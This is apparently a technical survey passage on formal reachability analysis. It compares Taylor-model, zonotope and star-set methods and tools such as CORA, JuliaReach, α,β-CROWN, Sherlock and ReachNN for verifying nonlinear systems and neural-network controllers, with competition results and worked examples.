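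TMJets first computes a Taylor series in time without any guarantee, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026). The coefficients are polynomials in the deviation from the centre of the initial set. TMJets derives the step size from the last two coefficients, then repeats the integration with intervals to bound the remainder. If the Picard check fails, it enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

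A tool can compute the polynomial from a Taylor series or by repeated Picard iteration. Ariadne, another Taylor-model tool, offers both methods. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) reports that the Taylor series method gives sharper error bounds after fewer iterations.

Wrapping has little effect on Taylor models because the polynomial keeps the relation between the current and the initial state, and only the remainder is a box. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) credits this property for the ability of Taylor models to propagate large initial regions over long times. The remainder can still grow over many steps.

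Flow* counters this with preconditioning. It stores each flowpipe segment as two Taylor models, one for the current step in local coordinates and one that relates those coordinates to the original initial state. Flow* has to combine the two before it can check a property accurately. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) notes that combining them can take a lot of computation, so part of the running time may come after the flowpipe is complete.

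A correct method can still be implemented incorrectly. Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two Taylor-model implementations while developing a separate proof checker. Their checker takes a Taylor model from an untrusted tool, along with some intermediate results, and verifies that the model encloses the solution. It handles polynomial equations and can certify benchmarks from the ARCH competition.

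### CORA's conservative linearisation

CORA can reuse its linear methods for nonlinear systems. At each step it approximates f by a linear function around a point x*, usually near the centre of the current set:

f(x) = f(x*) + J(x − x*) + L(x)

J is the matrix of first derivatives at x*, and L(x) is the linearisation error. CORA bounds L(x) over all states the system might visit during the step and treats the error as an unknown input to the linear system. Since those states depend on the error, CORA again has to guess a bound and then check it.

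In the example from Qian and Platzer, dx/dt = x². At x* = 1.125, the linear part is 1.266 + 2.25(x − 1.125), and the error is exactly (x − 1.125)². Suppose the tool first bounds the error between 0 and 0.15. With the error treated as an extra input in that range, the linear system stays between 1 and 1.495 during the step of 1/8. The true error there is at most 0.137, so the bound is valid. The uncertain input can move the final state by at most 0.022. CORA adds this to the zonotope by shifting the centre by 0.011 and appending a generator of length 0.011.

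The final enclosure runs from 1.142 to 1.495, and the true range is 1.143 to 1.481. The enclosure is tighter than the Taylor model above, which extends to 1.509 after the second pass. However, that model contains only the first power of t, and a higher order would improve it.

The linearisation error grows with the square of the distance from x*. A set twice as wide can therefore produce about four times the error, which then widens the next set. If the set becomes too wide, the enclosure can grow without limit, and the user has to split the initial set or switch to a more precise method.

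Linearisation can also happen once, before the analysis. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) trains a ReLU network to imitate f and uses a solver to prove a bound on the difference. The network is linear on each of many regions, so the result is a hybrid system with linear dynamics and a bounded disturbance, which SpaceEx can analyse. In the paper's experiments, the method performed comparably to Flow* on ordinary nonlinear models. It also worked on models that are not locally Lipschitz, which Flow* cannot handle.

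### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA has a more precise alternative that keeps the second-order terms of f and bounds only the remainder. But a quadratic function turns a zonotope into a curved set. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola. A zonotope cannot represent this curve exactly. The curve has zero area, but the smallest box around it has an area of 2.

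A polynomial zonotope can represent the parabola exactly. It multiplies each generator by a product of powers of shared factors such as α, which lie between −1 and 1 and can each appear in several terms. It can also contain ordinary generators, each with its own independent factor. Kochdumper and Althoff explain that calculations with the shared factors are exact but computationally demanding, while those with the independent factors are fast but often enlarge the set.

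Sparse polynomial zonotopes store only the combinations of factors that occur, whereas an earlier format stored all combinations up to a given degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, the earlier format needed 30,045,015 generators for a set that the sparse format describes with one. Second-order terms are still slow to compute. For a system with n variables, applying a quadratic map to a set takes time proportional to n⁴, compared with n³ for multiplying the set by a matrix.

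A polynomial zonotope can exactly represent any set that a Taylor model describes. The Taylor model's polynomial becomes the part with shared factors, and its remainder becomes independent generators. Wang and colleagues point out that a Taylor model of the flow is written in terms of the initial state, whereas a polynomial zonotope uses other variables. They therefore count polynomial zonotopes among the range methods, even though these can be just as curved as Taylor models.

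### Settings and their cost

The main settings trade precision against computing time in different ways:

| Setting | What an increase in precision brings | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time (orderT in JuliaReach) | a smaller remainder, so longer steps are possible | more terms to compute at each step |
| Order in the initial state (orderQ) | a closer fit to curved sets | for 12 variables, up to 13 terms per component at order 1, 91 at order 2 and 1,820 at order 4 |
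| Shorter time steps | smaller expansion and linearisation errors | more steps, and more wrapping if the set form is too simple |
| Smaller error tolerance | a smaller remainder | shorter steps or a higher order |
| Zonotope order (generators divided by variables) | less merging of generators | more vectors to multiply at every step |
| More support-function directions | a closer polytope around the set | a separate calculation for each direction |

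In the 2026 nonlinear category, JuliaReach solved six benchmarks, all with an order of 1 in the initial state (`orderQ`) and orders from 3 to 9 in time. A new user could reasonably start with similar orders and raise `orderQ` last, since its computational demands grow fastest with dimension. CORA's fixed zonotope orders ranged from 20 to 400. For a system with 15 variables, an order of 400 allows 6,000 generators. CORA also has algorithms that adjust their settings during a run.

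A small system can still need many steps. The Robertson benchmark describes a chemical reaction with three concentrations and a single known starting state, but some of its reactions are far faster than others. In the most extreme version, CORA took 25,960 steps and 310 seconds, while JuliaReach took 320,181 steps and 217 seconds. The tools had to show that the computed sum of the concentrations varied by less than 0.00001 at the end. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, did this in 0.2 seconds by proving that the sum never changes, which follows from adding the three equations. Looking for a conserved quantity is worthwhile before tightening a tolerance.

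### Initial-set size and dimension in the 2026 results

The Laub-Loomis benchmark is a model of enzyme activity with seven variables. The tools analyse it for 20 time units from initial boxes of three sizes, so that only the size of the initial set varies. Each table cell gives the computing time and the final width of the variable x₄, as reported by Geretti and colleagues. DynIbex is a library that combines Runge-Kutta integration with guaranteed error bounds.

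| Tool | Initial range ±0.01 | Initial range ±0.05 | Initial range ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s; 0.003 | 0.7 s; 0.019 | 0.9 s; 0.031 |
| CORA | 9.3 s; 0.004 | 17 s; 0.042 | 248 s; 0.060 |
| Ariadne | 24 s; 0.004 | 99 s; 0.029 | 299 s; 0.21 |
| DynIbex | 12 s; 0.01 | 29 s; 0.40 | 1,820 s; 2.07 |

For the largest box, x₄ starts with a width of 0.2, and JuliaReach proves that its final width is at most 0.031. DynIbex's final enclosure is therefore more than 60 times wider than the true set, even though the tool split the initial box into 64 parts. CORA's time rose sharply because linearisation was no longer suitable and its developers switched to the second-order method. JuliaReach used a looser tolerance for the two larger boxes, which helps explain why its time did not rise.

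The gap between methods is similar for two coupled van der Pol oscillators, a system with four variables that change over time and a coupling strength that is constant but may lie anywhere between 1 and 3. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds. CORA took 571 seconds and had to split the initial set into 13 subsets and add two artificial boundaries to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably. (The competition report's text lists CORA among the tools that did not finish, but the results table and the settings describe a completed run.) Ariadne did not finish because it would have needed too many splits.

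JuliaReach's speed does not carry over to every kind of model. On a ten-variable traffic benchmark with disturbances that vary over time, it finished in 32 seconds, compared with 152 seconds for CORA and 573 seconds for DynIbex. However, JuliaReach treated the disturbances as unknown constants, so it solved an easier problem.

The largest nonlinear benchmark is an electrical power network with 15 differential variables. Algebraic equations link these to further variables, and JuliaReach does not support such equations. DynIbex covered only 0.5 seconds of the 5-second time horizon because of the high dimension. CORA verified the system in 299 seconds, after its developers divided it into two subsystems to calculate the linearisation error. Fifteen variables is still an advance on the edition of the competition that Abate and colleagues cite, where the largest model had seven.

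Flow* took part in this category in 2019, according to *ARCH COMP19 Category Report*, but not in 2026, so the current results do not show how it compares with other tools on these benchmarks. However, Sasaki and colleagues report new results for neural-network control systems from CROWN-Reach, which runs Flow* on the plant.

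## Bounding the output of a neural network

At the start of each control period, an NNCS tool needs a set that contains every output the network can give for the current set of states. Dedicated network verifiers solve this kind of problem for a network on its own. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and the result is again verified, falsified or unknown. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, where the input set might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same.

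A controller with two neurons is enough to compare the methods:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

When x is negative, the first term equals −x and the second is zero. When x is positive, the first term is zero and the second equals x. In both cases u = −x, so this network is the same controller as in the earlier example, where the link between state and control was lost.

### Exact methods for ReLU networks

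A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If its input keeps the same sign across the whole input set, the neuron is stable and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. An unstable neuron requires two cases, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. The example has two unstable neurons and therefore four combinations, but the neurons' inputs are never both positive or both negative.

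Reluplex and its successor Marabou use constraint solving to look for neuron values that satisfy the network's equations but violate the property. The solver first ignores the ReLU conditions, which leaves only linear constraints. It then repairs the ReLUs whose values break those conditions, and if repairs keep failing for one neuron, it splits that neuron into its two cases. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds. In the worst case this takes exponential time. Reluplex could need several hours for a network with 300 neurons, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018).

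Mixed-integer programming gives the same question to a general optimisation solver. For a neuron y = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ a, y ≤ x + 1 − a, where a is 0 or 1

The constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal x when a = 1. The numbers in them come from the bounds on x, so the verifier must first bound the input of every neuron. Tighter bounds make the search easier.

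Exact star-set methods compute the whole output set instead of searching for a violation. *Extending Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the procedure for one layer:

1. Apply the layer's weights and constant vector to the star set.
2. For each unstable neuron, cut the set in two where that neuron's input is zero.
3. Set the neuron's value to zero in the negative part and leave the positive part unchanged.
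4. Pass all the resulting sets to the next layer.

*NNV* (2020), the paper that introduced the tool, uses star sets because they are easier than polytopes to map and to intersect with half-spaces. Polytopes would also work, because a ReLU network turns a union of polytopes into another union of polytopes. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, the exact star method was over 70 times faster than the same group's polytope method and almost 19 times faster than Reluplex.

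The number of sets can still double at every unstable neuron. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks. The method also requires piecewise linear layers, so it cannot handle sigmoid or tanh.

### Relaxing one ReLU

A relaxation encloses both cases of an unstable neuron in a single simple set. The enclosures below are for y = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and each area is measured in the (x, y) plane. The true graph consists of two line segments, so its area is zero.

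| Method | Enclosure | Area | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Zonotope | y = 0.5x + [0, 0.5] | 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Approximate star set | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 0.5(x + 1) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5(x + 1) | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | x ≤ y ≤ 0.5(x + 1) | 1 | −1 to 1 |

**Intervals** need only one quick pass through the network but keep no relation between y and x.

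**Zonotopes** keep a linear relation and add one generator for each unstable neuron. In the example, the new generator covers the uncertainty of 0.5. The enclosure is a parallelogram that includes negative values, which a ReLU can never output. A triangle would exclude these values, but it is not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. CORA used zonotopes in this year's competition for network verifiers.

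**Approximate star sets** can use the triangle because their coefficients can be subject to any linear constraints. The method in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) adds one new variable for each neuron that would otherwise split the set, so the result is a single star set. The mixed-integer constraints above describe the same triangle if the variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. The computing time goes into the linear optimisation problems that the tool must solve to bound the neurons' inputs. NNV also has a relaxed star method, which loosens the enclosure further.

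The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set can be tighter. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that relaxing every unstable neuron this way tends to make the sets too loose, so its method relaxes only some of them and keeps the rest exact.

**CROWN** encloses each neuron between two lines and then combines the lines into bounds for the whole network. For the example controller it works as follows:

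1. Bound the input of each neuron. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1.
2. Choose the lines. ReLU(x) lies below 0.5(x + 1) and above αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the output. For an upper bound on u, replace ReLU(−x), which has a positive sign, with its upper line, and ReLU(x), which has a negative sign, with its lower line. This gives u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − αx.
4. In a deeper network, repeat the replacement layer by layer until only the network's input remains.

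The lower bound follows in the same way with the lines exchanged. The result is a pair of linear functions of the input, and a simple formula gives their largest and smallest values over a box.

In general, if a neuron's input lies between −p and q, the upper line has slope q/(p + q). The area between the lines is smallest at α = 1 if q > p and at α = 0 if q < p. In the symmetric example, every α gives an area of 1, and α = 0.5 reproduces the zonotope's parallelogram. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used parallel lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues let the slopes differ, which improved the certified bounds by up to 26%. They could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

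CROWN also works for smooth activation functions. For tanh between −1 and 1, each bounding line passes through one end of the curve and is tangent to it at another point. The lines are about 0.816x + 0.055 and 0.816x − 0.055, so the enclosure is only 0.11 high. Between −5 and 5, the height is 0.96, almost half of the function's full range. CROWN therefore encloses smooth controllers tightly only while the inputs of their neurons stay in a narrow range.

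### How errors build up over layers

The bounds from one layer determine the enclosures in the next. If the bounds are too wide, some stable neurons appear unstable, and the remaining enclosures cover a wider range than necessary.

The error grows when several copies of the example controller run in sequence. Each copy reverses the sign, so ten copies return x. In a zonotope analysis, the first copy yields −x plus or minus 0.5, with a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The next copy encloses its ReLUs over this wider range, so it adds an error of 0.75. Each copy multiplies the range by 1.5, and after ten copies the range is about ±58.

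Intervals happen to give the exact range of −1 to 1 for these ten copies, but they are too loose for other combinations. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never more than 1 here, yet intervals allow values up to 2 because they bound each term separately, although the two terms cannot both be large. The zonotope's x-terms cancel in this sum, so its upper bound is exactly 1. Some tools therefore combine several kinds of bounds. With interval bounds on the neurons' inputs, the zonotope error in the ten copies grows by 0.5 per copy, so it reaches only ±5.

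Approximate star sets give the exact output range through all ten copies, but their bounds on the output for a given input gradually loosen. At x = 0, where the true output is zero, they allow outputs within ±0.5 after one copy, ±0.75 after two and ±0.999 after ten.

Splitting reduces all these errors. In the example, dividing the input range at zero makes both neurons stable in each half, so every method that keeps a linear relation is exact. Real networks have neurons that switch at many points, so one split is seldom enough. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits the input set for small networks and individual neurons for larger ReLU networks. Input splitting suits most controllers because they have far fewer inputs than an image classifier.

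The verifier α,β-CROWN adds splitting to CROWN. It also tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes α with gradient ascent, and it includes the constraints from each split in the bound computation (the β part). For smaller networks, it can call a mixed-integer solver, with the bounds it has already computed as a starting point.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN with and without adjusted slopes, but never splits. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap comes from the test cases, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed three benchmarks that exclude properties basic CROWN can prove. On ACAS Xu, which has no such filter, SuperSimple proved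 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

### Why an output range is not enough

In the earlier closed-loop example, the plant moves a state x to x + 0.5u in one control period, and the true next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The next table shows what each method gives for the range of u and for the next state:

| Method | Range of u | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, but only the range of u passed on | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
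| Interval | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Zonotope | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Approximate star set | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Exact, with the link to x | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A verifier that computes the exact range of the control input u but passes on only that range does no better than intervals, because it discards how u depends on the state x. The zonotope's range for u is 50% too wide, but its range for the next state is only half as wide as the one computed from the exact range of u, because the zonotope keeps that dependence and most of u still cancels against x.

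In the two CROWN rows, the best slope depends on whether the goal is to bound u or the next state. Slope 0 gives the exact range of u, while slope 1 gives a range twice as wide as it should be. For the next state, slope 1 is exact and slope 0 gives a set that does not shrink. A network verifier that adjusts its slopes to tighten the output range can therefore make a closed-loop analysis worse. NNCS tools need the linear functions themselves, ideally with slopes chosen for their effect on the next state.

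Another obstacle is that a network verifier must be given the input set in advance, but in a closed loop the input set at each period depends on how the plant responded to all the earlier outputs. Even a complete set of proofs about the network does not establish which states the plant will reach.

A network verifier can still answer some closed-loop questions if the user builds the plant into the network. In the VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve, each network combines a controller, the plant's dynamics and a safety certificate, a function that marks a region as safe. The verifier checks over the whole state space that the marked region satisfies the safety constraints and that no trajectory leaves it. If both properties hold, every trajectory that starts in the region stays safe for an unlimited time, and no flowpipe is needed to show this. Three tools solved all 12 instances, which have between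 two and six state variables.

This approach requires someone to find a valid certificate first, and the dynamics must have a form that the verifier accepts. Another benchmark checks the stability of a quadrotor moving in a plane, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. But its dynamics are a ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations, so a proof covers only the approximation. Extending the proof to the real equations would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

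### How large a network can be

VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for network verifiers, and Sasaki and colleagues describe their own competition as its closed-loop counterpart. An instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The table below gives the best result by a single tool in 2026 on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
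| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

The original analyses of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and three tools solved every one. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

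α,β-CROWN proved every property for VGGNet16, including ones covering a change in a single pixel and ones covering small changes in all 150,528 input values. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The traffic-sign networks, which use a sign function that jumps between −1 and 1, are about a hundred times smaller than VGGNet16, but no tool proved any of their properties, and all 36 solved instances are violations. On a set of 60 instances from networks trained to be easy to certify, the best tool solved 38. That set was chosen to include many instances that had taken α,β-CROWN over 100 seconds.

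On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed most instances where an attack could find one. ACT also had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

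The NNCS tools that also entered VNN-COMP did well on small networks and less well on large ones. CORA solved 184 of the ACAS Xu instances and NNV solved 177. On CIFAR-100, NNV solved 105 instances and CORA solved none.

The controllers in the closed-loop competition are far smaller than these image classifiers. The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and roughly 9,000 parameters. The spacecraft-docking network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 68,000 parameters, some 2,000 times fewer than VGGNet16. Even so, CORA returned "unknown" for the docking problem after 95 seconds because its computed set grew uncontrollably, although the simulations looked stable. An image verifier evaluates the network once, usually over small changes to one image. The docking analysis starts from a wide range of positions and velocities and must bound the network's output 40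 times in a row, each time over a set that includes the errors from all earlier periods.

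## Replacing the controller with a polynomial: Sherlock and ReachNN

Sherlock and ReachNN keep the link between state and control by replacing the network with a polynomial. At the start of each control period, they look for a polynomial P and an error bound e such that

P(x) − e ≤ N(x) ≤ P(x) + e, for every x in Xₖ

The polynomial only has to be accurate on Xₖ, the set of states at that moment, because the tool computes a new one for the next period. It then hands P and e to Flow*:

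1. Flow* stores Xₖ as a Taylor model in terms of the initial state. The tool substitutes this Taylor model into P and adds the interval from −e to e.
2. The result is a Taylor model of the control input, also in terms of the initial state. Terms above the chosen order go into the remainder.
3. Flow* encloses the plant's solutions for one period with this input held constant.

If the inequality holds in every period and Flow* encloses the plant correctly, the flowpipe is sound, as Huang and colleagues state in their first theorem. A controller with several outputs needs one polynomial for each output. Sherlock and ReachNN differ in how they choose P and prove the error bound e.

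### Sherlock: fit a polynomial, then bound its error

Sherlock originally computed only the output range of a ReLU network. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, extended it to closed loops. In each control period, their method does the following:

1. Sample. Evaluate the network at states drawn from the current set.
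2. Fit. Find a polynomial by least squares, starting with a linear function and adding higher terms if the fit is not good enough. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, which makes the later steps cheaper.
3. Simplify. Cover the set with boxes and replace the polynomial in each box with a linear function. The resulting piecewise linear function f differs from P by at most a chosen tolerance.
4. Bound. Use mixed-integer linear programming to find the largest and smallest values of N(x) − f(x).
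5. Widen the resulting interval by the tolerance on both sides.

The samples affect only how well the polynomial fits. The proof comes from the last three steps, which cover every state in the set.

Step 3 is needed because comparing the network directly with the polynomial produces a nonlinear mixed-integer problem, which current solvers cannot handle even for tiny networks. Replacing P with f makes every constraint linear. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU, as in the encoding described earlier, and another for each box of f. The number of boxes could grow very quickly with the number of inputs, so the tool splits the polynomial into a sum of parts and simplifies each part separately. For a quadratic polynomial, each part needs at most two variables.

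For a single ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the least-squares quadratic is about 0.469x² + 0.5x + 0.094. The ReLU is at most 0.094 below this curve and at most 0.040 above it. Seven linear pieces are enough to approximate the quadratic to within 0.01, and with that tolerance the proven error interval extends at most 0.02 beyond the true one on each side.

Dutta and colleagues give a larger example, the cart with a rotating weight. From an initial box 0.1 wide in each of the four variables, the fitted polynomial is

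u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The proven error e is about 0.018. Over the whole box the control input varies by about 0.43, but once the state is known, the remaining uncertainty is only 0.036.

An analysis that passes on only the output range has to allow for the full variation. When Dutta and colleagues combined Sherlock's output ranges with Flow*, the computed set for the cart became too large to continue after two control periods, even with an initial box only 0.01 wide. The polynomial method covered all 20 periods. The range-only combination failed on all ten of their main benchmarks, which have two to four state variables, controllers with 56 to 500 neurons, and disturbances that can vary over time.

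The polynomial method took between 6.5 and 57 seconds on nine of these benchmarks and 1,081 seconds on the tenth, a model of a car. Flow* took up 98% of the running time for the car, while bounding the error took up 93% for one of the controllers with 500 neurons, so it is worth checking which part of the analysis is slow before changing any settings.

Dutta and colleagues name two limitations. A large initial set either causes a large error or requires a polynomial of high degree. The method can also fail if trajectories move apart before they converge, because the computed set may grow too much. Splitting the initial set can help in such cases, but it requires more computation. They also write that the technique extends to other activation functions through piecewise linear approximation, but their experiments use only ReLU.

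### ReachNN: Bernstein polynomials

ReachNN does not fit its polynomial. It uses a formula that needs only the network's values on a regular grid. For one input between 0 and 1 and a degree d, the Bernstein polynomial of N is

B(x) = Σ N(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, d

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factors after N(k/d) are never negative and always add up to 1. B(x) is therefore a weighted average of the network's values at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with more weight on the points near x.

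When the network has several inputs, each variable has its own degree, and the weight of a grid point is the product of the weights for each variable. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of two variables needs 16 evaluations of the network, and one of degree 3 in each of four variables needs 256. If the inputs do not range from 0 to 1, the tool rescales them first.

ReachNN encloses Xₖ in a box to construct P, because the formula requires one. It still substitutes the Taylor model of the state into P, which preserves the link between state and control. But e has to hold on the whole box, which may be larger than Xₖ.

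For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is (x + 1)²/4. Its largest error is 0.25, at x = 0, compared with 0.094 for the least-squares quadratic. Raising the degree to 8 reduces the error to 0.137. Bernstein polynomials converge slowly where a function has a kink, and a fitted polynomial of the same degree can approximate the function much more closely.

A Bernstein polynomial of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. This includes ReLU networks, for which Taylor expansions are unsuitable because they need derivatives. ReachNN's error bounds require only that the network be Lipschitz continuous, which is true of networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or a mix of them.

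### The Lipschitz constant

ReachNN's error bounds use a Lipschitz constant L of the network on the box, which limits how much the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. The tool computes an upper bound on the smallest valid L, one layer at a time:

1. Use interval analysis to bound the input of every neuron in the layer.
2. Find the steepest slope of the activation function within those bounds. For sigmoid it is at most 1/4 and for tanh at most 1. For ReLU it is 1, or 0 if the neuron's input is always negative.
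3. Combine these slopes with the norm of the layer's weight matrix to get a constant for the layer.
4. Multiply the constants of all the layers.

The steepest slope can be much smaller within the bounds from step 1. If the inputs of a tanh layer all stay between 1 and 2, for example, it is 0.42 instead of 1.

Multiplying the layers' constants can still overestimate L, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. The earlier example controller, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), equals −x, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2.

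### Two ways to bound the error

Let wⱼ be the width of the box in variable j, dⱼ the degree of the polynomial in that variable and m the number of inputs. The theoretical bound needs no samples:

e = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · (largest wⱼ)

With L = 2, two inputs that each range over an interval of width 0.1, and degree (3, 3), the bound e is about 0.082. The bound shrinks only as the inverse square root of the degree, so reducing e to 0.001 would require a degree of 20,000 in each variable.

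ReachNN therefore relies on sampling in practice. It divides the box into a grid of cells, with pⱼ cells along variable j, and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre c of every cell. The bound is

e = L · √((w₁/p₁)² + … + (wₘ/pₘ)²) + the largest |P(c) − N(c)|

The square root is the length of a cell's diagonal.

Sampling usually proves nothing about the states between the samples, but here L limits how much can change between them. Take any state x in a cell with centre c. The error at x is at most the sum of three terms:

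- |P(x) − P(c)|, the change in the polynomial between x and c
- |P(c) − N(c)|, which the tool has calculated
- |N(c) − N(x)|, the change in the network between c and x

The distance from x to c is at most half the diagonal. If L is a valid constant for both the network and the polynomial, each changes by at most L times half the diagonal between the two points, and together they change by at most L times the whole diagonal. Since every state lies in some cell, the bound holds for the whole box. DeepNNC estimates its constant from evaluated points, but ReachNN derives L from the weights, which guarantees that the network is nowhere steeper than L.

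The published proof has a gap when the controller has more than one input. With a single input, a Bernstein polynomial is never steeper than the function it approximates. Huang and colleagues assume this also holds for several inputs, but it can fail. For example, the function min(1, √(x² + y²)) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree (1, 1) on the unit square is x + y − xy, whose steepest slope at the origin is √2.

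For a network with m inputs, the slope of the polynomial cannot exceed √m times L, so multiplying the first term of the bound by (1 + √m)/2 corrects the bound. The factor is about 1.21 for two inputs and 1.5 for four. ReachNN's L is often an overestimate, so the original bound may still hold, but the published proof does not guarantee this.

### The cost of sampling

The user sets a sampling precision δ, the largest acceptable value for the first term of the sampling bound. ReachNN then needs

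pⱼ = L · wⱼ · √m / δ

cells along each variable, rounded up. The number of samples is the product over all variables. The next table uses L = 2, widths of 0.1 and δ = 0.001:

| Inputs | Cells per variable | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 283 | 80,089 |
| 3 | 347 | about 42 million |
| 4 | 400 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 693 | about 1.2 × 10³⁴ |

A single control period requires this many samples. With four inputs, doubling L or halving δ multiplies the number of samples by 16. Sampling at this precision is infeasible for a controller that reads all twelve state variables of a quadrotor.

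A larger δ reduces the number of samples but increases e, which enlarges the computed set. The boxes in later periods are then wider and need more samples, so a larger δ does not always save time overall.

### The 2019 comparison with Sherlock and Verisig

Huang and colleagues first tested whether the polynomial was worth the effort on an example with two state variables and a controller that mixes ReLU and tanh, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. When they gave Flow* only an interval for the control input, the computed set grew uncontrollably within 25 control periods. With ReachNN, they proved that the system reaches its goal after 35 periods.

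They then compared ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on six benchmarks. In each, the system has to be inside a goal region after a fixed number of periods. The controllers are small, with at most 100 neurons in a hidden layer. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof:

| Benchmark (variables) | ReLU: ReachNN / Sherlock | Sigmoid: ReachNN / Verisig | Tanh: ReachNN / Verisig | Mixed: ReachNN |
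|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | 3,184 / 41 | 779 / unknown | unknown / unknown | 589 |
| 2 (2) | 128 / 3 | 280 / unknown | unknown / unknown | 543 |
| 3 (2) | 982 / 139 | 1,467 / 27 | 1,481 / 26 | unknown |
| 4 (3) | 396 / 19 | 253 / 7 | 244 / 7 | 108 |
| 5 (3) | 5,487 / 12 | no / unknown | unknown / unknown | unknown |
| 6 (4) | 7,842 / 33 | no / 34 | no / 35 | 10,032 |

"No" means that the system had not reached the goal by the period at which ReachNN stopped, not that the property is false. In benchmark 6, ReachNN stopped after seven periods with the sigmoid and tanh controllers, but Verisig proved that the system reaches the goal after ten periods with either controller.

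On ReLU controllers, Sherlock and ReachNN both proved all six properties, but ReachNN took 7 to 457 times as long, so users with pure ReLU controllers had little reason to choose it.

The results for smooth controllers are more even. ReachNN and Verisig each proved 6 of the 12 properties, including four that both proved. Only ReachNN succeeded with the sigmoid controllers in benchmarks 1 and 2, and only Verisig succeeded with the two smooth controllers in benchmark 6. ReachNN took 35 to 57 times as long as Verisig on the four properties that both proved.

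ReachNN was the only tool tested on the mixed controllers. It proved four of the six properties, although the proof for benchmark 6 took almost three hours.

The ReachNN paper attributes the long running times mainly to the number of samples, and the failed proofs to large error bounds. The polynomials' actual errors were often much smaller than these bounds. For benchmark 2, sampling over the initial box showed errors of around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU controller and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh controllers. The reported error bounds were about 0.009 for ReLU and 0.02 for the other two.

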